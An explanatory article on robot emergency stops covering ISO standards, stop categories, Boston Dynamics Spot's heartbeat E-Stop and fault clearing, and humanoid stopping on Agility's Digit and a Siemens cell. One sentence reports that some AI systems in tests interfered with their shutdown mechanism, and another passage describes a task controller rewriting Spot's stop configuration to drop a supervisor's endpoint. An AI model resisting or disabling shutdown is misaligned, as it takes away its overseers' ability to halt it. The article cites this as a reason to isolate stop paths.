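# Emergency shutdown switches for robots and androids: triggers, false stops, diagnosis and return to service

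## What an emergency stop is and what it must do

An emergency stop is a function that lets one person halt a machine's dangerous motion with a single action, usually pressing a red button, and keeps the machine halted until someone deliberately clears it. Engineers developed the rules for it on presses, conveyors and robot arms bolted to factory floors. Robots now also walk among people, carry passengers and assist surgeons, and stopping some of these machines abruptly can itself cause harm. Automatic monitors can also trigger a stop, since software can often react sooner than a bystander. For any of these machines, designers have to decide what triggers a stop, what the robot does in the next moments, and what someone must check before it runs again.

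A technician might see a factory arm swing towards a colleague who has reached into its work area, and press the emergency stop button (the trigger). If the arm is run by an RC90, a robot controller from the Japanese manufacturer Epson, two contacts inside the button open, the controller detects the break in both circuits, and its safety logic orders a stop (the decision). The arm halts, a lamp lights on the controller and "E.Stop" appears on the operator's screen (the reaction). Epson permits only buttons that stay down once pressed, and the arm cannot run while the button is down (the latch). Epson calls for a safety check before anyone releases the button, and what the check covers depends on the installation. In this case, someone has to find out why the arm swung towards a person (the diagnosis). The technician then releases the button and executes a RESET command (the reset). The arm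 should still not move until it receives a separate start command (the restart).

The first edition of the International Organization for Standardization's emergency stop standard, ISO (1996), shows much the same sequence as a timeline. The timeline begins when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary, and an emergency stop button cannot prevent harm that happens before then.

### Four ways to stop a robot

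The current edition of ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function that a person starts with a single action and that is meant to avert or reduce a hazard to people, the machine or the work in progress.

A protective stop starts automatically, without anyone pressing a button. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, describe one at Siemens, where a humanoid robot picks up and drops one-inch cubes in a conveyor cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain, a row of beams between two posts, covers the open side. When a person or the robot breaks a beam, a safety controller triggers a stop. The cell also has an emergency stop button. Ding and colleagues divide the process into detection (the curtain and button), evaluation (the controller) and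 reaction (how the robot halts), a division that safety engineers use for all kinds of stops.

The same robot has a lidar (a laser distance sensor) that stops it in front of obstacles. Although such an automatic stop can be useful in daily operation, Ding and colleagues leave it out of their safety argument because nobody has established how reliably it works or whether it is independent of the robot's other functions.

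With a hold-to-run switch, or dead man's switch, the robot moves only while a person keeps the switch pressed. Technicians use such a switch on the handheld panel from which they teach an arm its movements. The switch and the emergency stop button guard against different failures, although *Should Robots Have an Emergency Stop?*, an article on a robotics community site, treats either one as sufficient. A person who faints cannot press a button but will release a hold-to-run switch. A frightened person may clench the switch instead of releasing it, so many of these switches also stop the robot when squeezed hard.

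A remote kill switch sends the stop by radio or over a network, sometimes from a person who cannot see the robot. "Kill switch" is an informal name, so a remote command may or may not meet the requirements for an emergency stop. Distance especially complicates the reset. *Collaborative Cyborg Backpack Platform (CoBorg) Standards Presentation*, a set of slides by D'Ascoli, Lord-Fonda and colleagues on a robotics team at Carnegie Mellon University, quotes ISO 13850's requirements for wireless stops. If the radio link fails and then recovers, its recovery must not clear a stop that someone has already ordered. If the person with the remote control cannot observe the whole machine, the reset must require both releasing the remote button and using a fixed reset device on or near the machine, so that someone goes there and confirms that the reason for the stop has gone.

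Remote commands also do not specify how the robot should respond. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that industrial teams must define and approve in advance the state an autonomous robot enters when someone withdraws its authorization to act. For instance, an arm holding a heavy part over a walkway should not open its gripper.

Here, a "red flag" means any signal, from a person or a monitor, that should halt a robot and hold it for inspection. The safety standards have no such term, but it is useful because more kinds of signals should stop a robot than actually do. For example, a strange noise or a near collision may be a red flag long before anyone presses a button.

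### Stop Categories

How a machine stops is separate from who ordered the stop. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three Stop Categories by what happens to the power.

In Stop Category 0, the control system cuts power to the motors at once, and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically to a standstill. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference circuit that does this with two contactors (heavy electrically operated switches), which disconnect the motors as soon as someone presses the button. In Stop Category 1, the motors keep their power until they have brought the machine to a controlled halt, and then lose it. A typical example is a fast arm with a heavy load, whose drives slow it down along its path before its brakes close and the contactors open. Stop Category 2 is a controlled halt with the power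 left on. For example, an arm may pause while a worker places a part in front of it, holding its position with live motors until the worker steps back.

ISO 13850 allows only Categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, although *Should Robots Have an Emergency Stop?* lists all three categories and advises readers to fit a button for whichever stop they want. Category 2 is excluded because it leaves the motors powered, so a fault in the control software can set them moving again, and after an emergency nobody yet knows whether the software was the cause.

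The designer chooses between the two permitted categories by risk assessment. Cutting the power immediately is the fastest way to end the control software's control of the motors, but the drives can then no longer brake, and a part that the motors were holding up may drop. The choice is even harder for a walking robot, because it falls over when its legs lose power.

### What ISO 13850 demands

The emergency stop must be available and operational at all times, and it must override every other function in every operating mode. ISO's exception is that it must not impair other protective functions, such as the release of trapped people or fire suppression. Some equipment may therefore have to keep running through the stop. One of ISO's examples is a magnetic chuck, which grips a steel workpiece. If the chuck lost its current together with the motors, it could let go of a part that was still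 spinning.

Once someone has triggered the stop, it stays in force until a person resets it by hand, and until then no start command may affect the operations it has halted. The person resets it by disengaging the device, for example by twisting the button or pulling it out. Resetting only permits a restart and must never cause one. The maker's instructions must also tell operators to inspect the machine before they reset it. This is where the standard provides for diagnosis, though in far less detail than it gives to the button.

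The rule for automatic stops is somewhat looser. Under ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, a stop triggered by a safeguard such as a light curtain must last until it is safe to restart, but a manual reset is required only where the risk assessment shows it is needed. Any manual reset must have its own hand-operated device, work only if all the safety functions are in order, and not set anything in motion. Ding and colleagues apply the stricter rule to their whole cell, so after any stop, whether from the curtain or a button, an operator has to clear the cause and acknowledge it on a control panel.

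The latch can depend on a software setting as well as on the spring inside a button. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, a guide to one of its safety software modules, describes a choice between an automatic restart and a restart inhibit after someone releases the button. With the automatic setting, some other part of the control system has to keep the machine still. That setting is worth checking early when investigating an unexpected restart.

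ISO requires a design in which the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". A bystander who sees an arm about to strike someone should not have to wonder whether the stop will wreck a gearbox or drop a load. The designer must deal with those consequences beforehand, and the machine must stop without creating additional hazards or needing further help from anyone.

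The same reasoning applies to how much of a machine one button stops, which ISO calls its span of control. By default a button covers the whole machine. Designers may divide a large installation into sections if stopping all of it would create new hazards or needlessly disrupt production, but people must then be able to tell which button belongs to which hazard. Buttons are red, on a yellow background where possible, and D'Ascoli and colleagues give the permitted height as 0.6 to 1.7 metres above the surface the operator stands on. Ropes, bars, handles and foot pedals are also acceptable. For their own robot, an arm on a backpack frame, D'Ascoli and colleagues replaced a push button with the red pull cord from a treadmill, which the wearer could find and use more easily.

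ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids designers to substitute it for guards and other safety functions, because somebody has to be present, notice the danger, judge it correctly and reach the button. An arm moving at one metre per second travels another metre with each second of delay. A fence or light curtain protects people even when nobody is watching. Ding and colleagues therefore treat the light curtain and the cell layout as the main protection for people near their humanoid, and the button as an addition.

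Pressing the emergency stop does not make it safe to climb into a machine for repairs. ISO does not count the emergency stop as a way to prevent an unexpected start. For maintenance, workers use lockout, a planned procedure in which they isolate the machine from its energy supply and lock the isolating switch off. The standard also does not cover hand-held machines or machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. ISO opened a periodic review of the 2015 text in October 2025.

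### Wiring, failure rates and performance levels

A stop button has to work even after years without use, so its designers assume that something in the circuit will break. Epson requires "normally closed" contacts, which carry current until someone presses the button. A cut cable or loose plug also interrupts the current, which the controller treats as a press, so the robot stops. With a normally open contact, which closes only when someone presses the button, a cut cable could go unnoticed until someone pressed the button in an emergency and the robot didn't stop.

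Normally closed wiring does not help if the contact itself sticks shut. Epson therefore requires two contacts in each button, on two separate circuits, and the controller compares them. If one contact sticks, the other still stops the arm. If the two signals disagree for two seconds or more, the controller registers a critical error. Schneider Electric's guide also requires positive opening, which means that the button's own movement forces the contacts apart, without relying on a spring. The installer of an Epson button must test it before the arm receives any power. The installer starts the controller with the button held down and confirms that the emergency stop lamp lights, then releases the button, performs a reset, and confirms that the lamp goes out.

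Engineers grade the reliability of such a chain by its performance level (PL), which runs from a to e under ISO 13849-1. The grade is based on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFHD). A failure is dangerous if it would keep the robot running when it should stop, so a broken wire that halts the robot does not count. Grade a allows almost one dangerous failure per ten thousand hours of operation, and grade e allows fewer than one per ten million hours.

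An assessor works out the number from how much redundancy the hardware has, how long a channel runs on average before it fails dangerously, and what share of dangerous failures the system's own checks would find. In the Siemens reference circuit that Ding and colleagues use as their example, that share is at least 99 per cent. The assessor must also allow for events that disable both channels together, such as a power surge, because a second channel adds little protection against them. In the example, one failure in ten is cautiously assumed to have a common cause of this kind.

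The button in that circuit has a calculated rate of 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour. The safety controller's rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹, the sum of 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the processor, 1 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the output module. The rates are added because the stop fails if any one of these components fails. Both the button and the controller reach grade e. A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour is one failure in 200 million hours, so about one dangerous failure a year is expected among 23,000 such controllers running day and night.

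These impressive figures cover only equipment failures. A light curtain that works perfectly may be in the wrong place, and a camera monitor with no electronic fault may miss a child. PFHD also does not account for whether anyone is near enough to press the emergency stop in time.

### False stops and missed stops

Every stop function can go wrong in two directions.

| Error | What happens | What it costs |
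|---|---|---|
| False stop (nuisance trip) | The robot halts although there was no danger | Lost work, wear or damage from the abrupt halt, a robot that blocks the way; after many repetitions, people who ignore or disable the stop |
| Missed stop | There is danger, and no stop begins or the stop does not work | Injury or death, damage to the robot and its surroundings |

Most design choices trade missed stops against false stops. Normally closed wiring stops the robot whenever a cable breaks, which causes a false stop but keeps the broken cable from causing a missed one. This is easy to accept on a fixed arm, which merely stands idle until someone repairs the cable. A more sensitive monitor catches more real dangers but also causes more false stops. ISO 13850 leans towards stopping, because it does not require the person at the button to weigh the consequences. It also addresses false stops,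 with a section on preventing unintended operation, for example with a shroud around the button, and it lets designers limit a button's span of control for the sake of production.

Accepting false stops to avoid missed ones makes sense only if the machine is safe once halted. Where the halt itself can hurt someone, a false stop counts as a dangerous failure, and a PFHD that leaves it out is too low. Repeated harmless false stops can also lead to a missed stop if the crew responds by bridging the contacts of a button that keeps tripping.

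### The standard for service robots

ISO 13850 applies to machinery in general. ISO 13482 applies more specifically to robots that serve people outside factories, and in ISO's system a standard for a particular kind of machine takes precedence over a general one wherever the two differ. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers three types of personal care robot, which D'Ascoli and colleagues list as robots that carry a person, mobile servant robots with an arm, and wearable robots such as exoskeletons.

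A revision has been under way for several years. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft sent out for a vote in August 2024, widens the scope to stationary, mobile and wearable service robots in private and professional use. It drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that ride in lifts. Its chapter on control systems covers stopping functions, braking, restart interlocks and stability control, and an annex sets performance requirements for safety functions. The draft excludes toys, industrial robots, medical devices, military robots, flying and water-borne robots, and robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. It also has no requirements for robots in road traffic. It therefore does not cover surgical robots, robotaxis or humanoids working on industrial production lines.

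ISO lists the revision as a final draft in the approval phase, due to replace the 2014 edition. Intertek, a testing company, already calls it "EN ISO 13482:2026" on its webinar page, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. Manufacturers must follow such a standard only where a law or contract requires it.

ISO has also begun to draft requirements common to industrial and service robots. The April 2026 working draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, distinguishes the two by where they are used. An industrial environment is a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access, while people of any age or ability may use a service robot. Under this distinction, a humanoid changes from an industrial robot into a service robot when its owner moves it from a warehouse to a shop where customers walk, even though its stop button is the same.

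## Boston Dynamics' Spot: a stop triggered by silence

An Epson arm stops when a cable breaks, because the controller treats the missing current as a press of the button. Spot, a four-legged inspection robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, has no cable to its operator, so its software monitors a network link instead. A tablet or another computer has to keep sending Spot a message called a heartbeat. If no heartbeat arrives in time, the robot cuts the power to its motors, whether the cause is a crashed program, an empty tablet battery or a thick wall blocking the signal.

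Boston Dynamics calls this mechanism an E-Stop, but it combines two kinds of stop. Tapping the stop button on a screen triggers an emergency stop by remote command. If the timer runs out without anyone pressing the button, the robot makes a protective stop.

### From configuration to motor power

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, a page for programmers, sets out three steps: configuration, registration and check-in.

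A program configures the stop by sending the robot a list of endpoints, the programs that must stay in contact with it. Each endpoint has a role and a timeout, the longest gap the robot will accept between messages from that endpoint. Up to software version 3.2, exactly one endpoint had to hold a role named "PDB_rooted". The robot verifies that endpoint's communication in its firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. A new configuration erases all earlier registrations, and the robot then behaves as if someone had ordered an immediate power cut. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* therefore advises programmers to switch the motors off before changing the configuration.

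Next, each program registers as one of the endpoints on the list. In the simplest case, one tablet sends a configuration with a single endpoint and immediately registers as that endpoint.

The endpoint then has to check in repeatedly. The robot sends a number, called the challenge, and the endpoint must return its one's complement, the same number with every binary digit flipped. For example, the right response to 1011 is 0100. Each reply from the robot contains the next challenge. The first check-in always fails because the endpoint has not yet received a challenge, and programmers can ignore that error. After that, a wrong response does not reset the timer, so a program that had frozen and kept repeating an old message could not keep the robot running.

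With each check-in the endpoint also sends a stop level. NONE means that it has no objection to motor power. SETTLE_THEN_CUT orders the robot to come to a stop, sit down and then cut the power, and CUT orders it to cut the power at once. The service permits motor power only while four conditions hold:

1. The robot has a valid configuration.
2. Every endpoint in the configuration has registered.
3. Every registered endpoint has checked in with the level NONE.
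4. For every endpoint, the time since its last check-in is shorter than its timeout.

The fourth condition is *t − tᵢ < Tᵢ* for every endpoint *i*, where *t* is the present time, *tᵢ* is the time of the endpoint's last valid check-in and *Tᵢ* is its timeout. The robot therefore stops if even one endpoint stays silent until its timeout. Adding a second endpoint lets a second person stop the robot, but it also adds a second link that can fail and cause a false stop.

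NONE does not switch the motors on. A client has to send a separate power command, which matches ISO 13850's separation of reset and restart. But the latch is weaker than the one ISO requires, because the four conditions do not include a manual reset. If the link drops and the motors lose power, the service permits motor power again once the link returns and the endpoint sends NONE. A program could then switch the motors on without anyone having looked at the robot. A stop that someone ordered with CUT does survive a brief loss of the link, since the endpoint must send NONE to withdraw it, but the endpoint can do that from anywhere. *E-Stop*, by DroneDeploy, a company whose software controls Spot remotely, describes a "reset" command for this purpose. ISO requires someone to go to the machine when the remote operator cannot see all of it, and the site's own procedures have to include that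 rule.

### What happens to the legs

CUT corresponds to Stop Category 0 and SETTLE_THEN_CUT to Category 1. Boston Dynamics recommends SETTLE_THEN_CUT where possible, because a robot that suddenly loses motor power drops to the floor. The tablet also has a STOP button that makes Spot pause and stand with its motors on, as in Category 2. The button's label then changes to CUT POWER, and a second tap cuts the power.

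Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025), which covers the version of Spot with an arm on its back, classes the protective and emergency stops as Category 0. The stop function responds within 200 milliseconds. On flat ground the body sinks and the arm collapses, but on slopes and stairs the robot may tip over. The arm goes limp by design, because a stiff arm could flail, or prop the robot up and keep it from coming to rest. Operators should allow at least 1.2 metres in front and behind for the stop, and 2 metres to each side.

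Spot's minimum-risk condition is sitting on level ground, but the software cannot guarantee that the robot will be on level ground when the heartbeat fails. UW Robot Learning, a university laboratory that uses Spot, therefore forbids anyone, including the operator, from standing downhill of the robot during outdoor tests.

Spot also has a red button on its back that anyone close enough can press. Boston Dynamics introduced it with software version 3.3, which Motion and Mechatronics' *What's New in Spot Release 3.3* (2023) dates to June 2023, and promised that the robot would "quickly and safely sit down" when the button was pressed. DroneDeploy says the button cuts motor power. Both descriptions fit on a level floor, where the robot sinks when its motors lose power, but only DroneDeploy's fits on a staircase.

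Any one active stop, software or hardware, prevents the motors from receiving power, so a bystander's button press halts the robot even when the tablet is reporting NONE.

### How far the robot walks after the link fails

The timer restarts at each valid check-in. If the link fails immediately after one, the robot can keep walking for the whole timeout. Boston Dynamics' *The Spot Robot Specifications* (2023) gives a top speed of 1.6 metres per second, so with an illustrative timeout of 3.5 seconds, Spot could walk 5.6 metres before the stop began. The 200 milliseconds of response time could add 0.3 metres, and the stopping distance of the version with an arm could add another 1.2 metres. A cautious planner would therefore keep people about 7.1 metres away from any path the robot might take.

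A shorter timeout reduces that distance but makes lost messages more likely to stop the robot. Suppose an endpoint checks in once a second and one message in a hundred is lost at random. A single lost message stops the robot if the timeout is 1.5 seconds, while a 2.5-second timeout requires two losses in a row, which are a hundred times rarer under these assumptions. The table also includes a corridor dead spot where the robot has no reception for four seconds. All the numbers in the table except the walking speed are illustrative.

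| Timeout | Distance walked at 1.6 m/s before the stop begins | False stops from random losses | Effect of a four-second dead spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 2.4 m | About 36 an hour | Stops the robot |
| 2.5 s | 4.0 m | About one in 3 hours | Stops the robot |
| 3.5 s | 5.6 m | About one in 280 hours | Stops the robot |
| 5.5 s | 8.8 m | Practically none | Robot walks through |

The dead spot matters more than the random losses because radio failures tend to come in bursts. A calculation that treats each lost message as independent would give a timeout of 3.5 seconds, and the robot would then sit down in the same corridor on every round, where the operator's tablet could not connect to it. Someone setting a timeout should first walk the route and record the longest gaps between messages.

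The software allows the PDB_rooted endpoint a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, or more than 18 hours, but Spot's battery lasts about 90 minutes on average. A timeout near that limit therefore gives no protection against a lost link.

Programmers can also shorten the distance by sending movement commands that expire quickly and continually renewing them, as Boston Dynamics encourages. If each command lasted half a second, a robot at full speed would walk at most 0.8 metres after the last one, then stand still until the heartbeat timeout cut its power. This allows a longer timeout, which means fewer false stops. It helps less when the robot is following a long command, such as walking a whole inspection route by itself.

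### What changed in version 3.3

Cutting the power is a crude response to a lost connection, especially for a robot that inspects places far from its operator. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes a more flexible mechanism, added in version 3.3. A program gives the robot a policy, which is a list of actions with a delay for each, and every check-in resets the timer. In the document's example, the robot records an event after 10 seconds without a check-in and begins to walk back after 15. This gives it ten seconds to walk out of a dead spot before it shuts off motor power at 25 seconds. It turns itself off after 60.

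The drawback is that the robot goes unsupervised for longer. At full speed, it walks 24 metres during 15 seconds of silence before turning back. The designer can choose either a controlled stop followed by a power cut or an immediate power cut to both the motors and the computers. The immediate cut also makes it impossible to see through the robot's cameras or query it about what went wrong.

Since version 3.3, Spot can also run without a heartbeat, because a configuration may contain no endpoints and the robot needs no policy. Registering an endpoint still automatically creates a policy with the same timeout, but programmers may delete it. Boston Dynamics calls the deletion safe, but silence no longer triggers a stop on a robot with neither endpoints nor policies. Anyone who takes over such a robot has to check which policies are active, since the version number alone does not show this.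 According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes*, the new service left its trial phase with version 4.1, and the tablet and the company's fleet software, Orbit, now use it.

A smaller change in version 3.3 helps with diagnosis. If someone tries to switch on the motors after an endpoint has gone silent, the robot now returns an error that refers to the lost heartbeat. Earlier versions returned the general emergency-stop message, so an operator could not tell from it whether a colleague had seen a danger or the Wi-Fi had failed.

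### Triggers on comparable robots

Other manufacturers add triggers from inside the robot. Rainbow Robotics' four-legged RBQ may stop or cut motor power when it detects a fall, when its battery runs low, or when it receives an interrupt signal during an automatic mission. Husarion's wheeled Panther stops when its motor drivers report a fault, such as a torque spike, or when the heartbeat signal between its main computer and a separate onboard emergency unit is lost. On the wheeled Husky A300, an optional wireless stop engages automatically if the robot loses contact with the transmitter, according to MYBOTSHOP's *Robotic Manipulator Safety*.

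A low battery is an awkward trigger for a stop because the robot can predict it. A designer can have the robot return to its charger while it still has energy, and stop it only if that fails. A fall may already have caused harm by the time the robot detects it, and the stop is then meant to keep the legs from thrashing beside someone who comes to help.

Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* also show that two stop buttons for one robot can have different effects. The button on the RBQ's back puts all joints into strong damping, so the legs resist movement and the robot may settle to the floor. The button in the app cuts power to all motors. Rainbow Robotics tells operators to press the emergency stop immediately if they see abnormal motion, but not to use it for everyday stops, because repeated use makes the robot lose its controlled stability. This advice is sensible for this machine,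 but it requires people to judge whether a situation is serious enough, which ISO 13850 is meant to avoid.

The latch also varies. Husarion's *EMU Configuration* describes small switches inside the Panther that set how a stop ends. By default, a command from the robot's own computer clears the stop once the trigger has gone. In another position, someone must first press and release the physical button. In a third, the stop clears automatically as soon as the problem disappears. Another switch can remove the latch from the stop that follows a loss of communication. Two Panthers that look identical may therefore behave quite differently after the same fault, and Husarion tells owners to deliberately trigger and reset a stop before they rely on it.

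### Impostors, jamming and an independent stop path

The challenge tests only whether a program is responsive. It can't confirm who runs the program, since answering means flipping binary digits and requires no secret, or whether a person is watching. Boston Dynamics' *Estop*, the reference for the client library, describes a ready-made component that checks in periodically. A laptop running it will keep answering after its owner leaves, whereas a hold-to-run switch would stop the robot once the person let go.

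Spot uses separate measures to check identity. Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024) describes user accounts with passwords, access tokens that each work on only one robot, and encrypted connections. The robot also checks a digital signature on its own software before running it. Ordinary users can drive the robot, but only administrators can configure it.

None of these measures protects the radio link from interference. If losing the link stops the robot, anyone who can jam the link can stop the robot without a password. Boston Dynamics says it aims to keep unauthorized people from operating the robot and, "where possible", from disrupting it. That qualification is realistic. It makes more sense to accept that outsiders can cause false stops and to limit the harm from each one than to let the robot continue without a link. A robot that did so would also keep going after a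 real loss of control. To limit the harm, a site can keep people off the stairs while the robot climbs them, and give the robot a policy that tries a controlled stop before any power cut. Repeated losses of the link in one place deserve investigation, whether the cause is deliberate jamming or a badly placed antenna.

The physical button is even easier to misuse, as any passer-by can press it. Requiring a password there would defeat its purpose.

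The robot's legitimate software can also be a danger. The task controller, the program that carries out the robot's task, may itself be malfunctioning, so the stop should not depend on code or settings that the controller can change. Spot's software stop meets this requirement only in part. Signatures protect the code on the robot, and the firmware verifies one endpoint, but the configuration can be changed over the network. Suppose a site requires both a supervisor's tablet and the task controller to check in. If the controller replaces that configuration with one that lists only itself, the robot no longer stops when the tablet fails to check in. DroneDeploy treats such changes as a hazard. Its software joins the existing configuration where it can, and owners can forbid it to make any changes.

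UW Robot Learning keeps the tablet registered as an emergency-stop endpoint even when a program drives the robot. This is a useful precaution, but the tablet's stop command still has to pass through the robot's software to reach the motors. The button on the robot's back is a separate way to trigger a stop, and Boston Dynamics has also sold an add-on, the Spot GXP, that lets external hardware inhibit the motors. In tests, some AI systems have interfered with the mechanism meant to shut them down, which is another reason to prevent the task controller from accessing that mechanism.

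### Clearing faults

After a stop, Spot may fail to move even though every endpoint reports NONE. The cause is often a fault, a record of a problem that the robot or a connected device has reported. Boston Dynamics' *Faults* divides faults into three classes, and the class largely determines what the operator can do.

A system fault is a problem with the robot's own hardware or software, such as an overheating battery or a failed camera. It comes with an error code and a message. Operators resolve it by fixing the specific problem, for example by letting the battery cool or replacing it, or by having a camera repaired if it stays faulty.

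A behavior fault concerns the robot's movements and can block further commands. The robot marks each fault as clearable or not, and a single command removes a clearable one. At UW Robot Learning, users tap "Stand" or "Walk" on the tablet, which clears the fault and makes the robot right itself. If a fault is not clearable, software versions since 3.3 list the hardware faults that someone has to fix first. A fault that is easy to clear may still be serious. A robot that has fallen beside a person can stand again after one tap, even if nobody has checked why it fell.

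Service faults come from attached equipment and the programs that run it. For example, an extra sensor may stop responding. This equipment can send its own heartbeats, and Spot raises a fault if they stop. Programs can clear service faults by command, but Boston Dynamics tells developers to clear only those that their own program raised. An operator or developer should investigate unknown faults.

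When a service registers with Spot again, the robot clears all the faults associated with that service. An operator who restarts a sensor program to see whether that helps may therefore erase the fault that would have explained the stop. Spot keeps a history of system faults and can produce a "retro log", a file with data from the period before the request. Anyone investigating an unexplained stop should save the log and note the active faults before clearing or restarting anything.

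ManualsHive's *Boston Acoustics SPOT User Manual*, a mislabelled copy of Boston Dynamics' user guide, forbids handling Spot unless the motor lockout is on. The lockout is a separate hardware control that prevents the motors from starting, and a stop on the tablet does not replace it.

### What SpotCheck tests

Once the faults are gone, the operator can run SpotCheck, a self-test that calibrates the robot's joints and checks its cameras. Boston Dynamics' *About Spot* lists twelve leg joints and five pairs of stereo cameras. The robot must start the test sitting on flat ground, and by default the test program waits up to 212 seconds for a result.

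Boston Dynamics' *Spot Check* routine reports an error if the motors do not power on, if their power changes unexpectedly, or if the robot cannot stand up. It also reports an error if calibration takes too long, either of the load cells, which measure force, or of the end stops, the limits of a joint's travel. Other errors occur if the camera check times out, if the robot was not sitting at the start, or if its motion sensor detects sloping ground.

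The robot moves during SpotCheck, so the test cannot be the first step after an unexplained movement. Someone should first inspect the legs for damage with the motors locked out, and then clear the area. For the version with an arm, Boston Dynamics asks for three metres of free space on all sides. Owners can include SpotCheck in an automatic mission, as Boston Dynamics' *SpotCheck Mission Service* shows, to catch a drifting joint before it causes a fall.

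None of the listed errors concerns the stop itself, so a robot can pass SpotCheck with a timeout of 18 hours, a deleted policy or a broken red button. The operator has to test these separately, with the robot on level ground and nobody near it, by pressing each button in turn, then switching off the tablet's radio and timing how long the motors keep power.

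## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

When Spot loses motor power on a level floor, its body sinks between its four legs, but a humanoid robot that loses power while walking topples. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, and warn that a failed one could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person underneath it. In this report, for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, they treat balance as the main obstacle to letting such robots work among people.

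A machine is fail-passive if it is safe once its power is off and needs no further control. Fixed factory arms usually achieve this with brakes on their joints, which close when the current stops and hold the arm in place. A humanoid with locked joints stays up only if its centre of mass is above its feet, which is often not the case in the middle of a step. Prather and Keller therefore advise assuming that a humanoid's locked pose is unstable.

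A humanoid's minimum-risk condition is usually standing still on both feet, which takes continuous work. Under China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, a robot must update its estimate of its own posture at least 200 times a second and recalculate the movement of its whole body within 20 milliseconds, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (北京日报 [Beijing Daily], 2026). E Lei, whose institute led the drafting of the part on motion control, told the newspaper that a robot with slower updates can hardly move at all. A safe stop therefore depends on sensors, software and motors, one of which may already be faulty when the stop is triggered.

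Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap. Engineers know how to certify a stop that removes power, but cutting power to a walking humanoid is itself hazardous. Nobody has yet certified a stop that relies on the robot's balancing software instead.

### How the stop on Digit changed

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the American company changed the stop on Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. Up to the third generation, the only safety function was a remote emergency stop, so safety depended on a person noticing the danger and pressing a button.

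Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, which helped connect Digit to the other safety equipment on a site. But Digit followed the usual rule of stopping when communication is lost, so a radio fault between it and the controller created a new danger by making it fall over. On a fixed arm, the same fault would have caused only some lost work.

The next version of Digit had an onboard safety controller, an industrial computer separate from the main control system. It could step in if the main system had a software bug or made a bad decision. Agility also gave Digit a Category 1 stop for both the emergency stop and a lost link. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this keeps the motors on until the robot can stop without falling. The stop signals travel inside the robot over a protocol for safety-critical data (Robotics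 and Automation News, April 2025). Agility also added a control pendant for the customer's staff.

The onboard controller's safety functions meet performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). This level means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and Prather and Keller note that the standard for industrial robots typically requires it for the most critical safety functions. But the rating covers only the controller, so it doesn't ensure that the legs will keep the robot upright while it stops.

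Agility did not consider these measures sufficient for people to work beside the robot, so it kept every Digit in the field behind physical barriers. These barriers take up a lot of floor space. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, argued in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that no warehouse could put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots.

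On 15 September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. The robot continuously monitors its surroundings for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told *Ars Technica* that the response depends on the kind of human presence it detects (Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

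A robot that has lowered itself has less far to fall, and halving the height of its centre of mass halves the energy a fall can release. If it can also hold the low posture without power, it is fail-passive before anyone presses a button, and a later power cut, deliberate or accidental, would do little harm.

The robot has to begin lowering itself while the person is still some distance away, so the design relies heavily on detecting people early. Digit 5 does this with AI models running on an Nvidia computer. If the models fail to detect someone crouching behind a pallet, the robot won't stop for that person, even if every component is working. To address this, Agility wants to measure how often the models fail and why, and to keep monitoring them after deployment, when their performance may decline or the robot may meet conditions its developers did not foresee.

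According to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026), Agility is also working with FORT Robotics, a maker of safety equipment, on a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot at once, and on systems that would extend detection beyond the robot's own sensors. For example, a camera at the end of an aisle could detect a person Digit cannot yet see.

Digit 5 will not ship until 2027. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation for its robots, but the earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence of how well a humanoid stops for people who walk past it. Claims Journal reports that legged humanoids are still less predictable and more dangerous around people than similar wheeled robots.

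### Inside the Siemens cell

Ding and colleagues surrounded an existing robot, a G1 from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, with safety equipment whose reliability they could calculate, rather than redesigning the robot. Anything they could not grade would then have to be inside the robot. The G1 moves one-inch cubes in the cell, a small conveyor enclosure with a light curtain and a stop button.

In the detection stage, a person breaks a beam or presses the button, and a safety input module passes the change on. In the evaluation stage, the safety controller triggers the stop and latches it. Up to this point, the cell resembles any modern factory installation.

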